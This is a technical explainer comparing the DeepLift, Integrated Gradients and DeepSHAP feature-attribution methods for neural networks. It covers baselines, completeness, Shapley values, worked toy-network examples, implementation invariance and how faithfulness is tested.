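# Comparing DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP: faithfulness on perturbation tests and computational cost

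## What is being compared, and what it means for the data to grow

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a value in a row of medical measurements, a number for how much it contributed to that output. DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP do this for neural networks, and all three measure contributions against a reference input that the user picks. They can produce different numbers for the same network and input, and there is no ground truth for deciding between them. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, count this among the main reasons why disputes over attribution methods remain unresolved.

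### The network as a function

For attribution, a trained network is a function $f$ that takes $d$ numbers, the input features, and returns one number. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three intensities per pixel, so $d = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$.

The one number that comes out needs more care, because a classifier has many outputs. It first computes a raw score $z_c$, the logit, for every class $c$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

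$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To explain the label "camera", one has to choose whether $f$ is the logit or the probability of that class, and the choice changes the attributions. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of the softmax, applied to the sum of two features whose reference values are 0. The output at the reference is 0.5. If the features are 50 and 0, the output is almost exactly 1, and the first feature gets the whole increase of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still about 1, but each feature gets 0.25, so the first feature's score has halved even though its value has doubled. Attributing to the logit avoids this, because the first feature's score then rises from 50 to 100.

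Logits also have a weakness. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity depends on the input. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a small change to an image classifier that exploits this. The change badly distorted the heatmaps computed from logits but did not affect the classifier's predictions or the heatmaps computed from probabilities. For softmax layers, Shrikumar and colleagues propose subtracting from each feature's contribution its mean contribution over all classes, which removes this kind of shared term.

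There is no settled rule for whether to attribute a class's logit or its softmax probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) leans towards probabilities for Integrated Gradients and logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the choice as debated. Here $f$ is the logit of one fixed class unless stated otherwise, as in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

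Every method in a comparison should explain the same score. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) compared methods on handwritten digits. DeepLift explained a normalised version of the logits, while the other methods explained the network's final output, so some of the difference in their results may come from the score rather than the method.

### Why the gradient is not enough

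The gradient of $f$ at an input is a list of $d$ slopes. Slope $i$ is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model the slopes are the coefficients, and a coefficient times its feature's value is a good contribution score. The same product is a natural score to try on a deep network, where a single backward pass yields all $d$ slopes.

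A network with one feature is enough to break the idea. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is therefore 0, and so is the slope times the input. Yet $x$ is the only feature there is, and moving it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. The unit has saturated: the feature has already done its work, and a slope measured afterwards shows none of it.

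Large networks do this too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened thirty random photographs from black to their real intensities and ran them through a 22-layer image classifier. The probability of the top class flattened out for all thirty, in most cases by the time the image had reached a fifth of its full brightness. The logits flattened as well, so the softmax is not the only cause. In one photograph, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with probability 0.9938, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those regions raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966. This is only one image, but it shows fairly directly that the pixels with large gradients and the important pixels can be in different places.

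### Attribution, baseline, completeness

We can avoid this problem by measuring a finite change from a reference input, called the **baseline** $x'$, instead of measuring a slope. Common baselines are an all-zero input (black, for images), the mean of the data, and an example drawn from the training set. A **feature attribution** is then a list of scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one per feature, where $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the output at $x$ relative to the output at $x'$.

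**Completeness** is the requirement that the scores add up to the change they are supposed to explain:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The DeepLift papers call this property "summation-to-delta", and the SHAP literature calls a nearly identical one "local accuracy". The completeness gap is the computed difference between the two sides, and it serves as an error check.

In the saturated example, completeness alone determines the score because there is only one feature. With the input at 2 and the baseline at 0, that feature must receive a score of 1. With the baseline at 1.5, it must receive 0, because the output is 1 at both points. Both scores are correct, but they measure the change in output from different baselines, so an attribution can't be fully interpreted without its baseline.

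With more than one feature, completeness fixes the total and leaves the split open. Take a two-feature version of the same network, which Shrikumar and colleagues use to illustrate saturation:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. Both slopes at the input are 0, and resetting only one feature to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other feature is enough to keep it there. The scores have to sum to 1, but (½, ½), (1, 0) and (7, −6) all do.

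The **Shapley value** is a rule for choosing the split. It comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s for dividing a joint gain among players. Applied to a network with a single baseline, it works as follows. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the output moves at each switch. Repeat this for every possible order of the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average of the movements recorded at its own switch:

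$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{r} \left[ f(B_i^r \cup \{i\}) - f(B_i^r) \right]$$

Here $r$ runs over all $d!$ orders, $B_i^r$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in order $r$, and $f$ of a set is the output when the features in that set have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. In the two-feature example, whichever feature goes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each feature averages ½.

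Lundberg and Lee support this rule over others with a uniqueness theorem. They show that, once one has defined what it means for a feature to be absent, only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy and two further conditions: absent features score 0, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contribution stays the same or grows in every context. Filling in absent features from a baseline and averaging over the values they would plausibly take given the present ones are both defensible, but Sarpong and Commey point out that they generally yield different Shapley values when features depend on one another. The exact Shapley value also requires averaging over $d!$ orders. Ten features already have 3,628,800 orders, so for images and text the exact average is infeasible to compute and is approximated instead.

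### Where the three methods came from

All three methods appeared within about a year. In May 2016, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first version of DeepLift, which passes finite differences from a baseline back through the network in place of slopes. That November, *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, from a team at Google, introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages the slopes along the straight line from baseline to input. In the same month, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) argued that DeepLift can be read as a fast approximation to Shapley values. Fuller papers on Integrated Gradients and DeepLift followed in March and April 2017. In May 2017, Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper combined DeepLift's backward pass with Shapley values and named the result Deep SHAP, which used a single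 baseline, the average input. The many-baseline form that people now usually mean by DeepSHAP came later. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) rewrites SHAP values over a background set as an average of single-baseline attributions, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) calls the single average baseline incorrect for nonlinear models.

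### Faithfulness and plausibility

**Faithfulness** is how well attributions reflect what the model uses. It is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the attributions look to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because implausible highlights warn them of an error, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output.

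In their view, human judgement therefore has no place in a test of faithfulness. They understandably name Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper among the works that blur this distinction, since part of its evidence comes from two surveys, with 30 and 52 respondents. The respondents divided credit among the inputs of a simple function, and SHAP's results matched their answers more closely than those of rival methods did. This was more reasonable than it sounds, because the respondents knew the function. Nobody knows a deep network in that way, so the argument does not carry over to deep networks.

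Recent experiments also show this separation. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies training methods that steer a model's explanations, and reports that one training objective made models more robust to misleading shortcuts but lowered the measured fidelity of their explanations. The paper also cautions against reading too much into a high fidelity score, because a faithful attribution may accurately describe a model that relies on the wrong evidence.

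If people cannot judge faithfulness, it has to be tested using the model's own responses. A perturbation test alters some input features, records how the model's output changes, and compares that change with what the attributions imply. For example, they imply that removing the highest-scoring features should change the output most.

These tests do not all measure the same thing. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that any two of three established tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the concept of faithfulness, not to measurement error alone, because the concept does not specify exactly what an explanation implies about the model or which altered inputs are relevant to it. "Method A is more faithful than method B" therefore means "more faithful under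 this test". Jacovi and Goldberg stress that faithfulness is a matter of degree.

### Four quantities that can grow

Suppose a hospital explains a network's predictions about its patients. It might record twice as many measurements per patient, explain predictions for twice as many patients, or double the archive of past patients from which it draws baselines. People call all of these "more data", but they have quite different consequences. The number of steps in Integrated Gradients is a setting rather than data, but increasing it adds computation in much the same way.

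| Symbol | Quantity | Letters in the original papers |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | features per input | $n$ in Sundararajan and colleagues, $M$ in Lundberg and Lee |
| $n$ | inputs explained | none |
| $m$ | integration steps (Integrated Gradients only) | $m$ in Sundararajan and colleagues |
| $K$ | baselines per input | none |

A network that takes 10,000 features is a different function from one that takes 100, so comparing across values of $d$ also means comparing different models, unless the experimenter takes precautions. Completeness also implies that if the total change in output stays about the same, the average score per feature shrinks in proportion to $1/d$.

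Increasing $n$ does not change any individual attribution. It makes the averages reported by a perturbation test more precise (for independently drawn inputs, the standard error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$) and increases the running time. If the test is flawed, a larger $n$ gives a more precise estimate of the flawed result but does not correct the flaw.

$K$ is the number of baselines drawn from the archive, which is easy to confuse with the archive's size. Growing the archive to a million patients doesn't change the attributions if the user keeps drawing the same 100 baselines. $K$ affects how well the baselines represent the archive, and the one-feature network shows why their average can't replace them. Suppose the input is 2 and the archive holds two examples, 0 and 2. The feature scores 1 against the first and 0 against the second, which averages to ½. Against their mean, 1, where the output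 has already saturated, it scores 0. The other two methods can also use several baselines. Shrikumar and colleagues averaged DeepLift scores over several shuffled copies of each DNA sequence, and Integrated Gradients can be averaged over baselines in the same way. A comparison that gives DeepSHAP 100 baselines and the other two methods one each therefore partly measures the effect of the baselines.

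The archive may also be the training set. If the hospital retrains the network on the larger archive, $f$ changes, so the old and new attributions describe different models.

Finally, $m$ controls the numerical accuracy of Integrated Gradients, which approximates an integral with a sum of $m$ terms. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. The right $m$ depends on the model and the input, and researchers usually check whether it is large enough by measuring the completeness gap.

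## How the three methods compute their scores, and where they differ

Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and DeepSHAP all divide the change in output $f(x) - f(x')$ among the features, but by different rules.

Two small networks are enough to show the arithmetic and most of the disagreements. Both start from the baseline (0, 0):

$$A(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad \text{input } (2, 1)$$

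$$B(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1) - 1), \quad \text{input } (1, 2)$$

The output of $A$ rises from 0 to 2 and the output of $B$ from 0 to 1, so the totals to divide are 2 for $A$ and 1 for $B$.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from the baseline to the input, average each feature's slope along it, and multiply that average by the distance the feature has moved:

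$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Over a short stretch of the line, the output changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its movement, and these changes add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

In network $A$, the point at $\alpha$ is $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, so the two features sum to $3\alpha$ and the ReLU stays at 0 until $\alpha = 1/3$. Both slopes are 1 for the remaining two-thirds of the line, so each averages 2/3 and the scores are (4/3, 2/3). In network $B$, the point is $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$. The inner ReLU switches on at $\alpha = 1/2$ and the outer one at $\alpha = 2/3$, so both slopes are 1 for only the last third of the line, and the scores are (1/3, 2/3).

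Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points:

$$\phi_i \approx (x_i - x_i') \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \frac{k}{m} (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

This needs only ordinary gradients, so the network doesn't have to be modified. The sum satisfies completeness only approximately. With 10 steps, seven of the points in network $A$ lie beyond the corner of the ReLU, and the scores are (1.4, 0.7), which add up to 2.1 instead of 2. With 100 steps they add up to 2.01.

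Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from baseline to input, but other paths also give complete scores. The Shapley value is an average over $d!$ such paths, one for each order in which the features can be switched one at a time from their baseline values to their input values. These paths run along the edges of a box that has the baseline and the input at opposite corners, while the straight line is the box's diagonal. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is symmetric. Two features that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values should get equal scores, they argue, but a single path along the edges can give them different scores, depending on which feature changes first. The researchers acknowledge that averaging over all the edge paths also satisfies this condition.

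"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight path between them, $x_1$ is always smaller than $x_2$, so only $x_1$ has a nonzero gradient and Integrated Gradients returns (1, 0). The Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2), since neither feature can raise the minimum alone. The paper calls a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right. It also points out that the Shapley paths, which change one feature at a time, pass through hybrids of input and baseline that may not resemble the training data. The straight path avoids these hybrids, but a photograph at a fifth of its brightness may not resemble the training data either.

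### DeepLift: multipliers and the Rescale rule

DeepLift begins with two forward passes, one on the baseline and one on the input, and records the activation of every unit in both. Write $\Delta x$ for a unit's change between the two passes and $C(x \to t)$ for its contribution to the change in a later unit $t$. Shrikumar and colleagues define the multiplier as

$$m(x \to t) = \frac{C(x \to t)}{\Delta x}$$

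It plays the part of a slope, but for a finite change. Multipliers combine across layers in the same way that derivatives do. If $x_i$ feeds the units $y_j$, and these feed $z$, then

$$m(x_i \to z) = \sum_j m(x_i \to y_j) \, m(y_j \to z)$$

One backward pass therefore yields the multiplier from every feature to the output. The feature's score is its multiplier times $x_i - x_i'$.

What remains is a rule for each type of layer. For a linear unit $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the multiplier of input $i$ is the weight $w_i$. The bias $b$ is the same in both passes and drops out. For a nonlinearity with a single input, $y = \sigma(z)$, completeness leaves no choice, because the one input has to account for the whole change. This gives the Rescale rule:

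$$m(z \to y) = \frac{\sigma(z) - \sigma(z')}{z - z'}$$

When $z$ is very close to $z'$, the division becomes unstable and the ordinary gradient takes its place.

In network $A$, the ReLU's argument goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. The scores are (4/3, 2/3), the same as for Integrated Gradients. In network $B$, the inner ReLU's argument goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. The outer ReLU starts and ends at the same values, so its multiplier is also 1/2. The score is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 for $x_1$ and 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2 for $x_2$, which differs from the Integrated Gradients result.

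Besides handling saturation, the Rescale rule avoids the sudden jumps in score that gradients can produce. For a ReLU with a single input, a bias of −10 and a baseline of 0, the product of gradient and input jumps from 0 to 10 as the input passes 10, although the output has barely risen above 0. The Rescale score equals the output, so it rises smoothly.

### RevealCancel

The Rescale rule can hide a feature whose effect cancels another's. One way to build the minimum from a ReLU is

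$$\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

At (1, 3) the argument of the ReLU is −2. The ReLU outputs 0 both there and at the baseline, so its multiplier is 0 and the scores are (1, 0), as with Integrated Gradients. But if $x_2$ had stayed at 0, the ReLU would have output 1 and cancelled $x_1$ completely.

Shrikumar and colleagues' RevealCancel rule handles this by splitting the change in the unit's argument into a positive part $\Delta z^+$ and a negative part $\Delta z^-$. It measures the effect of the positive part twice, once without the negative part and once with it, and takes the mean:

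$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(z' + \Delta z^+) - \sigma(z')\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(z' + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - \sigma(z' + \Delta z^-)\right]$$

The formula for $\Delta y^-$ swaps the signs. Each part then has its own multiplier, $\Delta y^+ / \Delta z^+$ or $\Delta y^- / \Delta z^-$. In effect, $\Delta y^+$ and $\Delta y^-$ are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive inputs and the negative inputs. For the minimum function at (1, 3), $\Delta z^+ = 1$ and $\Delta z^- = -3$, which gives $\Delta y^+ = 1/2$ and $\Delta y^- = -1/2$. The final scores are (1/2, 1/2), the exact Shapley values.

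RevealCancel changes nothing when all the contributions to a unit have the same sign, as in networks $A$ and $B$. It can also give inputs nonzero scores when the unit's output doesn't change. Suppose a ReLU's argument starts at −2, one input adds 3 and another subtracts 2. The argument ends at −1, so the unit outputs 0 in both passes. Rescale gives both inputs 0, while RevealCancel gives them +1/2 and −1/2. If the sub-threshold activity is only noise, Rescale is the better rule. In a network that detects patterns in DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner scores by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer than by using RevealCancel throughout. "DeepLift" can therefore mean at least three different calculations, and libraries do not all support the same rules, so researchers comparing methods need to state which one they ran.

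### DeepSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's DeepSHAP keeps DeepLift's backward pass but derives the multipliers from Shapley values. For each small component of the network, such as a linear layer, an activation function or a max-pooling unit (which outputs the largest of its inputs), it computes the exact Shapley values and divides each by the change in the corresponding input to get a multiplier. It then uses the chain rule to combine these multipliers across the network.

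For a linear layer, Deep SHAP's multipliers are the layer's weights. For an activation function with one input, that input gets all the credit, so the multiplier is the same as under DeepLift's Rescale rule. In a network made only of these components, Deep SHAP and DeepLift with Rescale are therefore the same calculation if they use the same baseline. The two methods differ at max pooling. Lundberg and Lee use the example of three men with quiz scores of 5, 4 and 0, who together earn \$5 because the highest score was 5. With a baseline of 0, Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 rule credits the first man with all \$5. The Shapley values are \$3, \$2 and \$0, because either of the first two men could have earned the first \$4, which they split equally, and only the first could have earned the last \$1. Computing these values by brute force takes exponential time in the number of inputs, but Lundberg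 and Lee give a sorting-based algorithm that takes quadratic time.

The other difference is in the baselines. Lundberg and Lee used one, the average input. Chen, Lundberg and Lee give the current form in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*: run the calculation against each of $K$ baselines $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(K)}$ and average the scores,

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_i\left(x, x^{(k)}\right)$$

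The output with some features absent is the average of the outputs obtained by filling in those features from each baseline in turn. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of such averages, which equals the average of the weighted sums for each baseline. The Shapley value against the whole set of baselines is therefore exactly the mean of the single-baseline Shapley values. DeepSHAP replaces each term of this mean with a DeepLift approximation. Its scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the mean output over the baselines. This mean output generally differs from the output at the mean baseline.

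We can add a second baseline, (1, 0), to network $B$. The first feature has the same value in this baseline and the input, so it scores 0, and the second is assigned the whole change of 1. DeepSHAP averages these scores, (0, 1), with the first baseline's scores, (1/2, 1/2), to get (1/4, 3/4). The older procedure, one pass against the mean baseline (1/2, 0), gives (1/3, 2/3).

Integrated Gradients with the same two baselines gives (1/6, 5/6). This version is called Expected Gradients when the baselines are drawn at random from the data. Adding the second baseline lowered the first feature's score by 1/4 under DeepLift's rules and by 1/6 under Integrated Gradients. With the first baseline alone, the two methods' scores for that feature differed by 1/6, so the choice of baselines matters at least as much as the choice of method in this small example.

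All three methods give a score of 0 to any feature that equals its baseline value. With an all-black baseline, black pixels therefore always score 0, even if the network relies on them. Chen, Lundberg and Lee show this on small colour photographs, where dark regions received substantial credit when the baselines were 1,000 random training images instead. The choice of baselines also determines which comparison the scores explain. For a network that predicts death within 15 years, they explained one 74-year-old man's prediction twice. When the baselines came from the general population, age and sex were prominent. When the baselines were other older men, sex dropped out, age counted for less, and physical activity counted for much more.

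The same paper extends the method to chains of separate models, under the name Generalized DeepSHAP. A bank's loan model may, for instance, take in a credit score that another company's model produced. Let $h_j$ be the outputs of the upstream models, $\phi_i(h_j)$ the contribution of feature $i$ to $h_j$, and $\psi_j$ the score that the downstream model's explanation gives to $h_j$. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_j \phi_i(h_j) \, \frac{\psi_j}{h_j(x) - h_j(x')}$$

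with the fraction set to 0 if $h_j$ does not change. This is the chain rule for multipliers with whole models in place of layers. Each stage can use whatever method suits it, such as Rescale for a neural network or an exact Shapley algorithm for decision trees, provided that its scores are complete. The companies only have to exchange attributions and can keep their models to themselves.

### When Integrated Gradients and Rescale agree

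All the methods give the same scores in a linear model. The slope of feature $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, its multiplier is $w_i$, and changing it from $x_i'$ to $x_i$ moves the output by the same amount whatever order the features are changed in, so every method returns $w_i (x_i - x_i')$. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* for Integrated Gradients, Rescale and three related methods with a zero baseline. They also found that all the methods they tried performed alike on a shallow network that classified film reviews, apparently because each word contributed almost independently of the others. In a linear model, using the average of many baselines also gives the same scores as computing scores for each baseline and averaging them.

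For nonlinear networks, DeepLift's Rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation, except that at each nonlinearity it replaces the derivative $\sigma'(z)$ with the ratio $(\sigma(z) - \sigma(z'))/(z - z')$, the nonlinearity's average slope between $z'$ and $z$. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole network along the line from the baseline to the input, whereas Rescale averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately and multiplies the averages. Deng and colleagues classify Integrated Gradients as gradient-times-input and Rescale as layer-wise backpropagation based on their design, but place both in one family once the formulas are rewritten.

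Integrated Gradients and DeepLift's Rescale rule give identical scores for a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. The input to each hidden unit is a weighted sum of the features, so it changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, and the unit's average slope along the line is exactly the Rescale ratio. Network $A$ has this form apart from its trivial output layer.

A second layer of nonlinearities breaks the equality in two ways, and network $B$ shows both. The argument of its outer ReLU starts at −1 and rises to −1/2 at the halfway point of the line, with only $x_1$ contributing. Then the inner ReLU switches on, and the argument rises three times as fast to its final value of 1. It is above 0 for only the last third of the line, so the outer ReLU's average slope in Integrated Gradients is 1/3. Rescale uses only the end values, −1 and 1, and gets a slope of 1/2.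 This difference in slope accounts for the whole difference in the score of $x_1$.

The second source of error for $x_2$ is that the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. The inner ReLU is active along half of the line and the outer one along a third of it. Because the outer unit is active only when the inner one is, the average of the product is 1/3, whereas multiplying the two averages gives 1/6. Rescale multiplies 1/2 by 1/2 and gets 1/4.

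Deeper networks have more places where such errors can arise, although the errors may be small or cancel out. Ancona and colleagues tested both methods on digit classifiers with four kinds of activation function, a small photograph classifier, the much larger Inception V3 and two text classifiers. They concluded that Rescale is usually a good and faster approximation to Integrated Gradients, especially in simple models. Their evidence is somewhat indirect, because it comes from their sensitivity-n test, which compares each method's scores with how the network's output changes when features are removed. Two methods can do equally well on such a test even if their scores differ.

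Integrated Gradients and Rescale can agree with each other and still differ from the Shapley values. In network $A$, $x_1$ alone raises the output to 1 and $x_2$ alone leaves it at 0. Averaging each input's contribution over both orders gives Shapley values of (3/2, 1/2), while Integrated Gradients and Rescale both return (4/3, 2/3). In network $B$, Rescale happens to match the Shapley values, but Integrated Gradients does not.

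| Function and input, baseline (0, 0) | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift, Rescale | DeepLift, RevealCancel | Exact Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network $A$ at (2, 1) | (4/3, 2/3) | (4/3, 2/3) | (4/3, 2/3) | (3/2, 1/2) |
| Network $B$ at (1, 2) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

All the attributions in the table satisfy completeness, so the completeness gap can't be used to choose between the columns. The methods differ in how they divide effects that features produce together. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) show this in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* by expanding the network's output as a polynomial. A term that involves only one feature belongs to that feature, but a term such as $x_1^2 x_2$ has to be divided between two. At (1, 1) with a zero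 baseline, Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the powers, (2/3, 1/3), while the Shapley value divides it equally.

### Why products cause trouble

The Rescale rule covers nonlinearities with one input, but some networks also multiply two signals together. One example is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network for sequences in which learned "gates" scale other signals up or down. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLift diverged from Integrated Gradients on such a network and failed to give meaningful results.

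They illustrate the cause with the function

$$h(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

For the input (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. The Rescale multipliers of the two ReLUs are 1/2 and 1. This version of DeepLift has no special rule for the product of the two ReLUs, so it uses the ordinary gradient, which for each factor is the value of the other factor, here 1. The scores are therefore 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1 and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. They add up to 2, twice the actual change, because each factor is assigned the whole change even though it depends on both. Integrated Gradients gives 3/4 and 1/4, which add up to the actual change of 1.

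A remedy already existed. The 2016 version of DeepLift has a rule for products in which the multiplier of one factor is the mean of the other factor's baseline value and its actual value:

$$m_{x_1} = x_2' + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta x_2, \qquad m_{x_2} = x_1' + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta x_1$$

These are the Shapley values of a two-factor product, each divided by the change in its factor. With this product rule, the scores in the example are (1/2, 1/2). They satisfy completeness again but still differ from the Integrated Gradients scores.

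DeepLift's scores for a product of three or more factors can also depend on how the network groups the factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this problem in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older relative of DeepLift that passes the output itself backwards instead of a difference from a baseline. LRP's usual rule splits the relevance of a product equally between two factors. If $x_1 x_2 x_3 = 24$ and the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, they are 12, 6 and 6. DeepLift's product rule gives the same scores when the baseline is zero. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give each factor 8 for either grouping. The paper suggests that the attention layers of transformers, which also multiply signals, may have the same problem.

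### Two networks that compute the same function

The grouping of factors is one case of a general objection to DeepLift. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that an attribution method should satisfy **implementation invariance**: if two networks give the same output for every possible input, they should get the same attributions. They had raised the objection against the first version of DeepLift in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, and the 2017 paper gives this pair:

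$$P(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$$

$$Q(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$$

The inner parts of $P$ and $Q$ differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both networks output 0, so the two networks compute the same function. Both output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives the scores (3/2, −1/2) for both networks. DeepLift's Rescale rule gives (3/2, −1/2) for $P$ but (2, −1) for $Q$.

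The discrepancy comes from the position of the threshold of 1. In $P$ it is in the last unit, after the two features have been combined, and the multiplier of 1/2 in that unit shrinks both scores. In $Q$ it is in a unit that receives only $x_1$, so only the score of $x_1$ shrinks. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule not holding for finite differences. The rule does hold exactly along a single chain of one-input functions, because the ratios cancel, but it fails where several inputs meet. The total change must then be divided between the inputs, and the division depends on what each unit contains.

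The objection matters in practice because training may arrive at different weights for the same function depending on its random starting point, and attributions should not change for that reason. The objection also applies to DeepSHAP, which uses DeepLift to approximate SHAP values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy invariance, but this is true of exact SHAP values, not DeepSHAP's approximations.

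*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a rewrite of an image classifier that leaves its function unchanged but makes one variant of LRP shift nearly all of its attribution to image regions with no connection to the output. The rewrite adds pairs of units that carry signals from those regions and cancel each other. The LRP variant propagates relevance only through positive contributions, so it doesn't account for the cancellation. The same rewrite would not have this effect on DeepLift's Rescale rule, which keeps the signs, so equal and opposite contributions also cancel in the backward pass. Merging two successive linear layers into one doesn't change Rescale scores either. DeepLift's scores can still differ between networks that compute the same function, but the LRP result doesn't measure by how much.

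Chen, Lundberg and Lee, who defend DeepLift, concede that their method does not guarantee invariance. They recommend it mainly for debugging and for finding scientific leads to investigate further, when models are too large for slower methods. For high-stakes decisions, they advise running a method with such guarantees to completion or using an interpretable model instead. They also cite earlier work which found that many modified forms of backpropagation produce scores that do not depend on the network's later layers, with DeepLift as the exception.

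The RevealCancel rule partly addresses this problem. It returns (3/2, −1/2) for both networks in the pair above, which is also the exact Shapley value, but it does not guarantee such agreement in general.

Invariance ensures that equivalent networks get the same scores, but not that the scores are good. The plain gradient, for example, is invariant but still gives 0 to a feature that has saturated. Someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its function might even want the scores to reflect its internal structure. But Rescale was not designed to report structure, and a user who sees (2, −1) cannot tell how much of it comes from the function and how much from the network's structure. The objection is fair in a comparison of faithfulness that judges the methods only by inputs and outputs, because $P$ and $Q$ respond identically to every altered input, and such a test therefore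 cannot justify giving them different scores.

### What DeepSHAP has to assume

DeepSHAP's scores approximate Shapley values only under certain assumptions, the first of which concerns how to represent a missing feature. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a conditional expectation, in which the missing features vary as they plausibly would given the known ones. To make this easy to compute for a network, they assume that the features are independent, so the missing values can come from any example. They then assume that the model is linear, so one average example can replace all of them.

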